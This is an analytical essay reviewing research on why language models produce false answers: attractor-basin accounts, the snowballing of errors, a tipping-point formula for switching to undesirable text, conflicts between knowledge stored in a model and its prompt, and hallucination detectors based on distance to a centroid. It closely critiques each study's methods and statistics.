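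The choice of prompts also matters. The Amazon prompt gave 10 correct and 10 false completions, so it favors neither answer. On prompts like that, a swap that only restarted the model would correct and corrupt answers at equal rates, so an asymmetry would be much better evidence of a basin.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the text with a different design. One run would write "Naypyidaw" and another "Yangon", and both would be forced to continue with the same neutral words, such as "is a city that". The experimenter would then swap the hidden states at the last shared word, so each text would keep its original city name. If each run went on to describe the city named in its text, the commitment would come from the text. If each described the other city for many words afterwards, the commitment would come from the hidden state. The experimenter could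 also test for recovery and a threshold by mixing the two states in gradually increasing proportions and tracking whether the gap between the runs closes over later layers.

### Predicting the error before the first word

Akarlar also tested whether the risk of a false answer is already present before the model writes anything. He fit a linear model to predict the share of a prompt's 20 completions that were false from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. At layer 15, the correlation between predicted and observed shares was 0.776. With shuffled labels, 99% of correlations were below 0.357, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation was already 0.62 at layer 0, where the hidden state reflects little more than the last few words.

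Grouping the same hidden states into five clusters accounted for 55% of the variance in the false-answer rate. One cluster consisted of 13 prompts with false premises, 12 of them bifurcating. Akarlar calls it the "saddle" cluster because its prompts seem to lie near a basin boundary. On this view, the prompt determines which of a few regimes the model enters, and sampling then determines the outcome within that regime.

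Within a single category, the hidden states predicted much less. The correlation was −0.05 for invented entities and −0.20 for false premises. It was 0.45 for single facts, but with only 14 prompts that could be chance. Nearly all the invented-entity prompts produced mostly false answers, so there was little variation to predict. The false-premise prompts varied much more, from 5% to 100% false answers, but the hidden states still didn't predict which prompts had the higher rates.

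A prompt's category predicts its false-answer rate better than the hidden states do. Guessing each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of 0.84 on Akarlar's published counts, and the six categories account for 75% of the variance. The linear model may therefore be detecting only the kind of sentence, which would also explain why the signal appears so early. The "retrieval" cluster's label is also misleading. The cluster contains six factual prompts with an average false-answer rate of 7%, which matches the six questions about presidents, and the model answered those correctly only twice in 120 attempts.

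### Errors that grow once written

Researchers had described how models commit to an early error before anyone used basins to explain it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. The models tended to answer before explaining. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained another false claim, such as factors that don't multiply to the number. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

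Asking about a claim in a separate question removes the wrong answer from the text but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The models then recognised many of their claims as false, which suggests that the wrong answer had helped to produce them. These are old models, and the experiment didn't examine hidden states, but the result supports the ordinary explanation of commitment, that models tend to continue a text consistently.

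### A formula for when the text switches

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, *Patterns*, 8 October 2026) analyzes a simple version of this feedback to predict when a model that has been producing desirable text will switch to undesirable text. The prediction depends on three vectors: C for the conversation so far, B for desirable content and D for undesirable content. It also uses dot products such as C·D, which are large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

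The formula follows from a single attention head with its matrices removed, so that each item's vector serves as query, key and value. Suppose the context contains the prompt C followed by n copies of B. The newest item is B, so attention weights the prompt by exp(B·C) and each copy of B by exp(B·B). Apart from a positive scaling factor, the head's output is

exp(B·C) C + n exp(B·B) B

The model next writes whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with this output. D wins when

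exp(B·C) C·(D − B) + n exp(B·B) B·(D − B) > 0

Setting the left side to zero and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

If the prompt is more similar to D than to B, the model writes D immediately. If the prompt favours B but B·D is larger than B·B, each copy of B adds a little support for D, and the model switches to D after about n* copies. If the prompt favours B and B·B is larger than B·D, each copy of B adds support for B, and the model never switches.

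For example, take the prompt C = (1, −0.5) and the items B = (1, 0) and D = (1.05, 0.5), and let the model write only B or D. The prompt's dot product is 1 with B and 0.8 with D, so the model starts with B. After one copy of B, B scores 1 and D scores 0.925. After four copies the scores are equal, matching the formula's n* = 4, and after five D scores 1.008 while B still scores 1. The model then writes D. It attends to that D, which strongly favours another D, so it keeps writing D.

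A delayed switch requires B to be more similar to D than to itself, which is only possible if D is a longer vector than B. If all the vectors had the same length, the model would switch at once or never. A vector's length has no obvious connection to whether its content is harmful or false.

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the theory, Johnson and Huo call the bad output a stable attractor and the good output only metastable. This resembles Akarlar's asymmetry, but nothing in the formula favors bad answers. Swapping the labels gives a model that starts badly and then improves, and the physicists also present conversations of that kind. The attraction acts only through the written items, as in the program that reads its state from a sheet of paper. The formula also involves no chance. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*,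 a 2025 version of the theory, describes the tipping point as "hard-wired" from the start of the response. The formula therefore can't explain why one prompt gives "Yangon" 17 times and "Naypyidaw" three times, although it could describe how each answer persists.

### How well the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested the formula on seven open models. Six have 124 to 410 million parameters, and the seventh, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion. To locate B and D for a prompt such as "Is the Earth flat?", they averaged the hidden states of six desirable phrases ("The Earth is round") and six undesirable ones ("The Earth is flat"). Across three prompts and seven models, in 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later. Excluding two cases near the boundary,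 it was correct in 18 of 19.

The coin-toss baseline is too easy to beat if most cases fall in one class. In the February preprint, which covered the six smaller models, the formula scored 16 of 18, but always predicting an immediate switch would have scored 13. The test also checks only the order of events, not the value of n*, which is the formula's distinctive prediction.

The February preprint also uses the same averages to define the prediction and the outcome. A switch occurs when the current state's dot product with D reaches its dot product with B. As an independent check, Johnson and Huo had another language model sort 704 generated sentences into good and bad, and people who sorted them by hand agreed with it. The bad class included off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as false or harmful ones. Small models that always choose the most likely token often start repeating themselves,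 so some of these switches may lead to nonsense rather than false answers.

It is less clear whether one attention head can stand in for a whole model. The 2025 *Multispin Physics* version predicted that the behaviour of a model with many layers would be only "very crudely similar". In the May 2026 preprint, Johnson and Huo separately tested 50 complete transformer layers with random weights. All 50 produced a D item within 12 steps, 40 of them at step 5, where the formula had predicted step 4. This suggests that the parts the formula omits change the result little, but each test used a single untrained layer. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory across layers and reports, based on 360 prompts, that tokens in GPT-2's later layers, except the last, attend mostly to themselves. If so, only a few layers would do the mixing that the formula describes.

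The May preprint also tracks C·(D − B) through Pythia-12B's 36 layers. For the flat-Earth prompt, it grew to 405 times its early value, compared with 25 times for a question about the capital of France. But the early value is close to zero, which inflates any ratio, and hidden states get longer with depth, which increases dot products even when the angles don't change. The contrast between the prompts is more informative than the 405-fold growth, though it depends on a single factual control.

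The order of questions can change how a model answers them. *Physicists propose formula to detect undesirable AI responses*, a UA.News report, describes a test in which GPT-2 answered questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm. Its answers were acceptable when the vaccine question came first and concerning when it came last. In the same report, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who wasn't involved in the work, objected that the theory reduces a complex system to one small component, ignores safety training and was tested only on older models. Johnson replied that newer systems work on the same mechanical principles.

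The choice of categories is a larger limitation for studying false answers. Johnson and Huo count some accurate but dangerous answers as bad, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*. According to Nautilus, the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate, and less well when several compete or the meaning depends on a "not". The Myanmar prompt would suit it, with B built from sentences about Naypyidaw and D from sentences about Yangon. A fair test would collect many such pairs and check whether the formula predicts the city the model names more accurately than the model's next-token probabilities do.

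## How does a model decide when its prompt contradicts what it has stored?

Researchers haven't found a single rule. The outcome depends on how often the model met the stored fact in training, on the wording of the prompt and on what certain attention heads do with it. Liang and colleagues explain conflicts as competition between basins. But a learned habit of ignoring the prompt explains some of their results better, because their model ignored it even when it had nothing stored about the question.

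A typical conflict is the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Warsaw is the stored answer and London is the one in the prompt. The user could want either, since someone asking about a novel or a corrected document would want the model to follow the text. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tried 62,992 such pairings of countries and wrong capitals. Pythia-1.4b, which has 1.4 billion parameters, gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the stored one 43%. The stored answer was more common for countries that appeared often in the training text, and in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

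### Codes that no model could already know

It's hard to tell which real facts a model has stored and how firmly. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, and giving each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters and 36 layers.

They left the model's own weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes chosen weight matrices:

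W → W + BA

B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, so adapting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix requires training 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. One adapter changed the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens attend to which (attention routing). Another changed the value matrices, which determine what information passes between them (attention content). A third changed the MLP layers, and a fourth changed all of these.

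In the first version of the training, every example had the same wording, "Q: What is E000836's code? A:", with a different entity each time. The model saw each code about 1,000 times, and all four adapters learned to recite every code perfectly. The MLP adapter needed 8,260 training steps, the attention-content adapter 17,240 and the routing adapter 30,620. Liang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are the main place where such associations are stored.

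The comparison is uneven because the MLP matrices are larger, so with the same eight columns and rows, the MLP adapter has roughly six times as many trainable numbers as the routing adapter. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the content adapter is the smallest and still learned faster than the routing adapter. Models can also store facts outside their MLP layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that can itself map a country to its capital.

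### Conflicts after training on one wording

Liang and colleagues then put a code in the prompt and asked the model for it. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the prompt's code, depending on whether the model had a stored code for that entity. The middle column comes from only 30 trials per adapter.

| Adapter placed on | Nothing stored | Stored code agrees | Stored code differs |
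|---|---|---|---|
| Attention routing | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Attention content | 92% | 53% | 87.5% |
| MLP | 39% | 63% | 59% |
| All of these | 30% | 20% | 40.5% |

With the adapter switched off, the model answered with the prompt's code more than 99% of the time. When the prompt's code differed from the stored one, the model never gave the stored code. The remaining answers contained neither code.

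The model may have followed the context largely because it couldn't retrieve the stored codes. It could recite them only in the exact wording it had trained on. Recall fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers changed the word order, asked for a completion or gave just the entity's name. Telling the model to use its own knowledge in a conflict didn't produce any stored codes either.

In one row of that wording test, an apparent exception, the routing adapter still scored 100% when context came before the question. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that routing tolerates changes in format. But the four adapters' scores in that row (100%, 53%, 63% and 20%) are the same as in the middle column above. If these are the same trials, the right code was in the prompt and the model could have copied it.

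With the MLP adapter, the model reported the prompt's code 59% of the time when the stored code contradicted it and 39% of the time when nothing was stored. If the two codes were competing, a contradictory memory should have made the prompt's code harder to report than no memory at all. The content adapter did much worse when the codes agreed (53%) than when they differed (87.5%). Liang and colleagues attribute that drop to a bottleneck where both sources write into the residual stream, but a bottleneck should hurt at least as much when the sources disagree. The gaps are too large to be sampling error, though differences between the prompts might have contributed.

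The failures are also milder than the percentages suggest. In the published examples, the MLP adapter turned 93810 into 93819 and 24592 into 24599, so it copied four digits out of five. The adapter on all the matrices copied "1686" from 16863 and continued with "Fourth Street's". Liang and colleagues suggest that the first four digits trigger recall of a stored code, which then determines the fifth. If so, the wrong digit should often match a stored code, particularly the entity's own code when it has one. The repeated 9s look more like a default digit than a recalled one, but Liang and colleagues could check this with the outputs they already have.

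(The preprint labels the entities in the MLP examples as untrained, but E000000 and E000001 are within the range used for training. Some of the trials behind the 39% may therefore have involved a stored code after all.)

### Training on 53 wordings

In the second version, the researchers used 53 templates, including direct questions, commands, database queries and conversation snippets. They replaced words with synonyms in a quarter of the examples and put an irrelevant sentence before a tenth. With the MLP adapter, the model now recited every stored code in the test, even for 50 questions with unfamiliar wording. But it could no longer read codes from the prompt. When an entity had no stored code and the prompt supplied one, the model gave the supplied code 0% of the time.

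Conflicts also disrupted the stored codes. Accuracy on the stored code fell from about 77% at the first digit to near chance at the end, while output entropy stayed flat. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the prompt gradually pulling the model away from the stored code's basin without any sign in the output probabilities.

Part of the decline could occur without any such pull, because after one wrong digit the model is continuing a code it never learned. Suppose each digit has a 77% chance of being right when all the earlier ones are right, and digits after an error are right only by chance. The whole code would then be right 0.77⁵ = 27% of the time, and the fifth digit would be right about 34% of the time.

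A fall to 10%, the accuracy of guessing a digit at random, would need some further cause. But the preprint also reports that the model got 32% of whole codes right in a set of 50 conflicts, so it must have got the last digit right at least 32% of the time in that set. A separately trained adapter got 56% of whole codes right in a set of the same size. So we don't know how severe the disruption is, or whether it gets worse from digit to digit.

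Flat entropy isn't surprising either. After about 1,000 repetitions of each code, the model has learned to put nearly all its probability on one digit whenever it answers a question about a code, so its entropy will tend to be low whatever causes the error.

The extra text might also disturb recall without offering a rival answer. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues found that changing the context can change which fact a model retrieves, even without altering the factual meaning. They compare the model to an associative memory in which words in the prompt serve as clues. An added sentence could weaken the clue for the right code whether it names a different code, the same code or no code. Liang and colleagues could separate these possibilities by running the agreement test on the adapter trained with 53 wordings.

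### A deep basin or a learned habit?

Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to read context to the deep basins that varied training creates. But the test used entities the model had never learned, which have no stored code and, by the paper's own account, no basin. A deep basin for a learned entity such as E000836 doesn't explain why the model can't repeat a code from the prompt for an entity outside the training set.

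A more direct explanation is that no training example rewarded the model for reading a code from the prompt, and several templates taught it to do the opposite. One began "Given the list below" but supplied no list. Others put the question after a remark that Alice owns a car or that 2+2=4. In each case, the model had to ignore the surrounding text and answer with the stored code. A model that learned this well would also ignore a code supplied in the prompt.

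The preprint also contradicts itself about whether the training data contained refusals. One passage describes 1,000 extra examples that taught the model to refuse questions about unknown entities, but another says the data contained no refusals. If those examples were included, the model was trained to refuse the same kind of question it was then expected to answer in the context test.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, show mathematically how the balance of training could determine which source wins. Their toy transformer learns to recall a fact about a subject and to repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. When a prompt calls for both, the stored answer wins if

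exp(C₂)C₄ > exp(C₁)C₃

and the answer from the prompt wins otherwise. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly attention favours the context clue and the subject. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly each then promotes its answer. For example, if C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the prompt wins by 7.4 to 5.4. Raising C₂ to 1.5 increases the stored side to 9.0, and the stored answer wins.

The learning rate and the number of examples of each task influence these coefficients. Training only on recall should therefore favour stored answers, as Liang and colleagues found after training on 53 wordings. The switch at a threshold comes from comparing two scores and doesn't require states to converge. The toy model has two layers with one attention head each, so it shows only that a habit could produce the result.

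Adding some context-reading examples to the 53-template training would be a good test. If the model could then read from the prompt and still recite its stored codes as reliably as before, the earlier failure was a habit. If it learned to read from the prompt but its recall weakened, that would support a trade-off between reading and recall. Testing the existing model on an unrelated reading task, such as finding a phone number in a paragraph, would show how far the failure extends.

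### Looking for the basin inside the model

Liang and colleagues also compared the hidden state during a conflict with two reference runs, one that followed memory and one that followed the prompt:

Δ = ‖h_conflict − h_memory‖ − ‖h_conflict − h_context‖

A negative Δ means that the state is closer to the memory run. After training on one wording, Δ was about −15 at the first digit and rose to about +28 in the late layers by the last two digits. After training on 53 wordings, it stayed between −120 and −150 in the late layers. The paper concludes that memory had captured the states throughout.

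However, the researchers switched the adapter off for the context run but not for the memory run, so the distance to the context reference includes every change the adapter makes. Suppose the adapter shifts all states by the same vector of length 100, and the memory and context states would otherwise be 10 apart. A state that followed the prompt perfectly would then be 10 from the memory reference and 100 from the context reference. Δ would be −90, which would count as capture by memory.

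The interpretation is also hard to square with the answers. If memory held the states at every digit, the model should have written the stored code, but its accuracy on that code fell as it wrote. At the first digit, the state's nearest centroid did belong to the right entity in 96% of conflicts. But the average distance to the nearest centroid was 102, compared with 22 in ordinary recall. The distance was only modestly useful for predicting which answers would be right. (The same preprint uses it, with much better results, to detect answers about facts the model never learned.)

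An experiment with random noise provides better evidence that stored codes resist small changes. The researchers added noise to the token vectors entering the model while it recited codes that the prompt did not contradict. The table gives approximate error rates over 300 trials per setting.

| Noise setting | Trained on one wording | Trained on 53 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 6% |

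By the 2% setting, the model trained on 53 wordings also failed almost every time. These settings understate the total noise because they apply to each of the 2,048 coordinates separately. At 1%, the whole noise vector is about 45% as long as a typical token's vector. The results therefore show real tolerance to noise before errors rise steeply. But they cover only the output, so they can't show whether the disturbed hidden states moved back toward the undisturbed ones.

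They also make it unclear what "deep" means. Elsewhere the preprint attributes the model's loss of the ability to read its context to deep basins, but here it describes the codes learned from 53 wordings as shallower and wider. It calls them shallower because the raw gap between the model's scores for competing tokens was about 17, compared with 21 after training on one wording.

### Splitting the Jacobian

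The Jacobian describes how a layer responds to a small change in its input. If a push changes the incoming state by δ, the layer's output changes by approximately Jδ. The residual stream carries the original push forward as well, so afterwards the total push is δ + Jδ. We can split any square matrix J into two parts:

J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

The symmetric part, S, stretches or shrinks the push along a set of perpendicular directions, and the antisymmetric part, A, has a rotating effect. A symmetric matrix gives the slope of some energy-like landscape, and Hopfield's proof that his network settles also relies on symmetric connections, so Liang and colleagues treat symmetry as a sign of memory retrieval.

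They found that the MLP layers dominate the Jacobian and that attention becomes more symmetric in the middle of the network. For attention they used

J = Σ aₕ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ

summed over the heads. Here aₕ is how much the last token attends to itself in head h, and the two matrices determine what that head reads and writes. On their symmetry score, where higher means more symmetric, layer 15 scored 0.64. Weighting all the heads equally gave 0.02. A single head accounted for much of the difference, with 81% of its attention on the last token itself and a score of 0.71. Models from five families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters all showed a peak in the middle layers, but it was lower in larger models.

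Liang and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers shape the basins and that the symmetric attention heads contract states within them. But symmetry doesn't establish contraction. The matrices −0.5 times the identity and +0.5 times the identity are both symmetric, yet one layer halves every push if J is the first and increases every push by 50% if J is the second. In the two-basin map from the opening section, the state is a single number, so the map's Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, both at the attractors and at the boundary between them.

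Contraction doesn't require symmetry either. If J subtracts half of a push and adds 0.3 times the same push turned through 90°, J isn't symmetric, but the push still ends up 42% shorter. To test for contraction, the researchers would need to check whether δ + Jδ is shorter than δ in every direction. That test would cover only the neighbourhood of one state, and establishing two basins requires following states on both sides of a boundary through many layers.

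The attention formula also omits the terms most relevant to a conflict, which carry a code in the prompt from other positions to the last token. It describes only how the last token's state affects itself, with the attention weights held fixed.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the energy hᵀJh could distinguish entities a model had learned from those it had not. At layer 29, the energy reached an AUROC of only 0.651, which they report as a negative result, while distance to the nearest centroid separated the two groups perfectly. Using only the symmetric part of J gave identical scores, and they take this as confirmation that the antisymmetric part carries no extra information. But hᵀAh is zero for every antisymmetric matrix A, so the scores would be identical whether or not the antisymmetric part carried extra information.

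### Heads that copy and heads that recall

The other main explanation is that particular attention heads determine the outcome. Yu and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4b raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London", then changed the strength of the most influential heads. When they multiplied one head's value vectors by −0.7, the share of answers that matched the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that matched the stored fact fell to 4%. The negative multiplier reversed the head's contribution instead of just removing it.

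Strengthening the same head had less effect, raising the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mostly promoted words related to geography, and weakening it didn't increase prompt answers on a broader set of facts. It therefore seems to help the model recall places rather than control the balance between memory and context in general.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended this approach by removing several "memory heads" or "context heads" in the later layers. Removing context heads increased the use of stored knowledge by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%.

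*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that a stored answer can also win because attention heads suppress the answer given in the prompt. Its prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, favoured the prompt's answer in 96% of cases. Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the difference between the two answers' scores. The two heads that most favoured the stored answer, "Apple", attended to "Google" and lowered its score, without particularly raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of stored answers from 4% to 50%. Because the heads acted mainly on the score of "Google", this doesn't look like a state moving into a basin for "Apple".

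Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that many prompts did not meet the intended criterion. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the misleading sentence. But GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so the stored answer was weak or missing in nearly half of them. The main findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, but the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning the repeated sentence into a question also weakened the answer from the prompt, which suggests that part of the original effect came from simple repetition.

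Li and colleagues found that a head's role can change with the prompt. In Gemma 2B, removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the stored fact. When a whole paragraph argued for the false answer, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

The effects of changing several heads didn't simply add up. When the prompt contained a persuasive false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the best head raised it to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. This may be because each change alters the input to later heads, some of which then behave differently.

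To get around this, Li and colleagues ran the model twice. They saved the outputs of a few chosen heads in the first run, then added scaled copies of them in the second. Across six sets of facts, Gemma's accuracy on prompts with a persuasive false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. The stored facts were therefore still available even when the model almost never output them.

### Where the two accounts disagree

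The two accounts overlap, since attention could move a state between basins that the MLP layers create. Both can also explain why common facts are harder to override, because frequent training on a fact could deepen its basin or strengthen a head's contribution. But they predict different results from changing the relevant heads.

The adapter that stopped the model from reading its prompt changed only MLP weights, so the attention heads that normally copy from the prompt still have their original weights. An experimenter could run the same prompt with the adapter off, save the outputs of those heads and insert them into a run with the adapter on. If the model stopped using the prompt because the copying signal was weakened, the prompt's code should reappear. If the model is in a deep basin, later layers should cancel the insertion, shrinking the gap between the hidden states with and without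 it.

A second test would be to change a head's strength gradually. Suppose the rest of the network gives "Warsaw" a lead of 5 points over "London" in the raw scores, and one head adds 3 points to "London". If an experimenter multiplies the head's output by s and the contributions add, the lead becomes 5 − 3s, which falls steadily as s increases and reaches zero at s = 1.67. If there are two basins, the lead should barely change at first and then collapse. The experimenter would have to plot raw scores, because probabilities can show a plateau and a steep edge in either case. Interactions between heads, like those in Gemma, could also bend the line, so a sudden drop would be convincing evidence of two basins only if smaller changes to the hidden state also faded over later layers.

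The noise experiment suggests a third test, since some codes presumably tolerate more noise than others. If noise tolerance and resistance to a contradictory prompt both reflect the depth of a code's basin, the codes that tolerate the most noise should also be the most resistant to contradictory prompts. If copying heads determine the outcome, their attention to the code in the prompt should predict it better than noise tolerance does.

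## When a fact was never learned, does the invented answer have a basin?

Experiments have not yet established whether an invented answer has a basin. Liang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and that the hidden state drifts through a region with no attractor while the readout still produces a confident answer. Their main evidence is that such states lie far from the average states of stored facts. But they computed a separate average for each stored fact and none for the invented answers, and judging by their published numbers, this seems to explain most of the separation. Studies of other models attribute invented answers to internal signals that respond to familiar names, without invoking basins.

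### Distance to the nearest stored fact

Liang and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model with the memorised codes, using the MLP adapter trained on 53 wordings. For each entity i, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from a few standard wordings of the question, taken just before the model writes the first digit. This average is the entity's centroid, mᵢ. For any question with hidden state h, they then computed

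margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

gap = (distance from h to the second-nearest centroid) − margin

For example, if the two nearest centroids are at distances of 20 and 130, the margin is 20 and the gap is 110. A stored fact should have a small margin and a large gap, because its state is close to one centroid and far from the others. The table gives the averages for 450 questions.

| Question | Number | Correct | Output entropy | Margin | Gap |
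|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entity | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 | 111.4 |
| Learned entity, unfamiliar wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 | 97.3 |
| Learned entity, different code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 | 39.5 |
| Unlearned entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 | 9.4 |
| Unlearned entity, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 | 4.1 |

Over all 450 questions, margin separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. The difference looks much larger if a detector has to catch every hallucination. Among the 200 ordinary questions about learned entities and the 100 about unlearned ones, any margin threshold between 32 and 104 catches all 100 hallucinations without rejecting any correct answers. An entropy threshold that catches them all also rejects 99.5% of the correct answers.

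The 99.5% figure depends on a single hallucination, the one with the lowest entropy. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.981 on these 300 questions, so it misranked about 380 of the 20,000 possible pairs of a correct and a false answer. That one hallucination accounts for 199 of the misranked pairs. These counts imply that an entropy threshold that caught 90 of the 100 hallucinations would have rejected at most about 9% of the correct answers.

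Liang and colleagues also write that about 13% of the hallucinations had near-zero entropy and looked just like correct recall. If entropy did not separate these from correct answers at all, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.935. The correct answers must usually have had even lower entropy than these hallucinations.

### Every learned entity has its own centroid

When a question is about an entity the model has learned, the model's state can be close to a centroid built from other questions about that entity. If the model never learned the entity, no such centroid exists, so the state can only be close to another entity's centroid.

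We can remove this advantage using the published averages. The nearest centroid to a learned entity's state is almost certainly its own, so the second-nearest belongs to a different entity. The average distance to that second centroid is the margin plus the gap, or 22.0 + 111.4 = 133.4. For unlearned entities, the average distance to the nearest centroid is 133.1. Without their own centroids, learned entities would be no closer to a stored fact than unlearned ones are.

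A model that had memorised nothing could produce the same pattern. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector for the entity's name and a vector for the question's wording. Questions about E000836 would cluster around its centroid, and questions about E002000 would cluster just as tightly around theirs, which was not computed. A fairer test would compute centroids for both groups from the same wordings and compare how tightly the states cluster around them. If learned facts are attractors, the hidden states for different wordings should end up closer together for learned entities than for unlearned ones.

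One result suggests that training on varied wordings does bring the states for one entity together. When the researchers trained the MLP adapter on a single wording, margin had an AUROC of 0.434, slightly worse than guessing, so having a centroid doesn't guarantee a small margin. But the single-wording model still recited every code perfectly, so a model can evidently recall a fact without the compact cluster that Liang and colleagues treat as its basin.

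How well margin separates learned from unlearned entities also depends on the layer. On a separately trained adapter, the separation was perfect at layers 29 and 30, but AUROC fell to 0.725 at the final layer. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the last layers preparing the output. That is plausible, but it would mean that the states only pass through these clusters, as they do through some of Chytas and Singh's.

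Even a fair measurement of distance wouldn't show which basin a state is in, because a state can be close to one attractor and still end at another, as in the two-basin map. To show that an unlearned entity's state is in no basin, an experimenter would have to push it slightly and find that the push doesn't fade in later layers. The noise experiment with the stored codes covered only learned entities.

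A margin detector would also reject many correct answers in ordinary use. With the adapter switched off, the same model reliably copies codes from the prompt. There is no reason for its hidden state to be near a stored centroid when it does this, so the detector would probably flag the answer as invented.

### Capitals, languages and continents

To test facts from ordinary training, Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 196 questions (120 about capitals, 40 about official languages and 36 about continents) without any adapter. The model got 149 right. Margin separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.622 for entropy. Liang and colleagues treat this as their main evidence that basins aren't a by-product of the adapter.

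The centroids make this result hard to interpret. The researchers built a centroid for each of the 149 questions the model had answered correctly, using three wordings of the question. They built none for the 47 it got wrong. They then scored the same 196 questions, so whether a question had its own centroid already showed whether the model had answered it correctly.

We can repeat the earlier calculation here. The average margin was 44.7 for correct answers and 87.5 for wrong ones. The average gap for correct answers was 36.2, so the nearest centroid belonging to a different question was about 80.9 away on average. Excluding each correct answer's own centroid therefore removes about 85% of the difference in margin.

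A simple control would be to label 149 of the questions "correct" at random, build centroids for those, and score all 196 again. If margin still came close to 1.000, the original score would be weak evidence of what the model knows. The remaining difference, between 80.9 and 87.5, could reflect stored knowledge or the mix of questions.

A linear probe on the same hidden states scored 0.809, and Liang and colleagues conclude that margin captures structure the probe misses. But the margin calculation already included the labels of the questions being scored, which a probe normally has to predict without having seen them.

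The researchers also tried centroids from capitals alone on the other questions, which removes the problem. The AUROC was 0.171 for languages, meaning that wrong answers were usually closer to a capital's centroid than right ones, and 0.528 for continents. Combining the two sets gave 0.849, which is higher than either separate score. That can only happen if the sets differ, with the model getting more questions right in the set that lies closer to the capitals, so the 0.849 comes from telling languages and continents apart.

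A small network trained on capitals to predict margin did better, scoring 1.000 on languages and 0.620 on continents. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that being in a basin looks much the same whatever the fact. The perfect score on languages adds little support, because entropy also scored 1.000 there. On continents the network scored higher than entropy, which got 0.512, but the difference is weak evidence because there were only 36 questions.

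### Common misconceptions

Margin did less well on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.858, but this was still above entropy (0.656) and a linear probe (0.689). The same problem applies, since the researchers again computed the centroids from the correct answers they then scored. They marked only 59 of the 817 answers as correct. Because they did this by looking for listed phrases, some of the other 758 may have been correct but worded differently.

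Centroids from capitals scored 0.476 on TruthfulQA, slightly worse than guessing. Liang and colleagues give two incompatible reasons why the method does poorly on these questions. When discussing limitations, they write that the method degrades on adversarial reasoning questions because no stored basin exists. In an appendix, they write that the model produces the misconception from a well-formed but misleading basin.

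Those explanations predict opposite margins. If there is no basin, the state should be far from every centroid, and margin should detect the error. If there is a misleading basin, the model would be recalling the falsehood as it recalls a fact, and margin would detect the error only if the falsehood's centroid was missing from the list. Margin scored 0.999 on the category called Misconceptions, which is evidence against the idea that the method fails on misconceptions. But the score doesn't show that misconceptions lack basins, because correct answers had centroids and misconceptions had none.

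### Invented codes that belong to someone else

Another result in the preprint conflicts with the claim that invented answers have no basin. Liang and colleagues classified 60 questions about unlearned entities by how the hidden states moved. In 31 cases, the state entered a stored entity's basin, and in the other 29, it wandered without settling. Output entropy was lower in the cases where the state entered a basin (0.16 against 0.44, p = 0.019).

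If this classification is right, the less confident invented answers occur because there is no basin, and the more confident ones come from a basin that belongs to the wrong entity. The second case is closer to Akarlar's view that false answers have their own basins.

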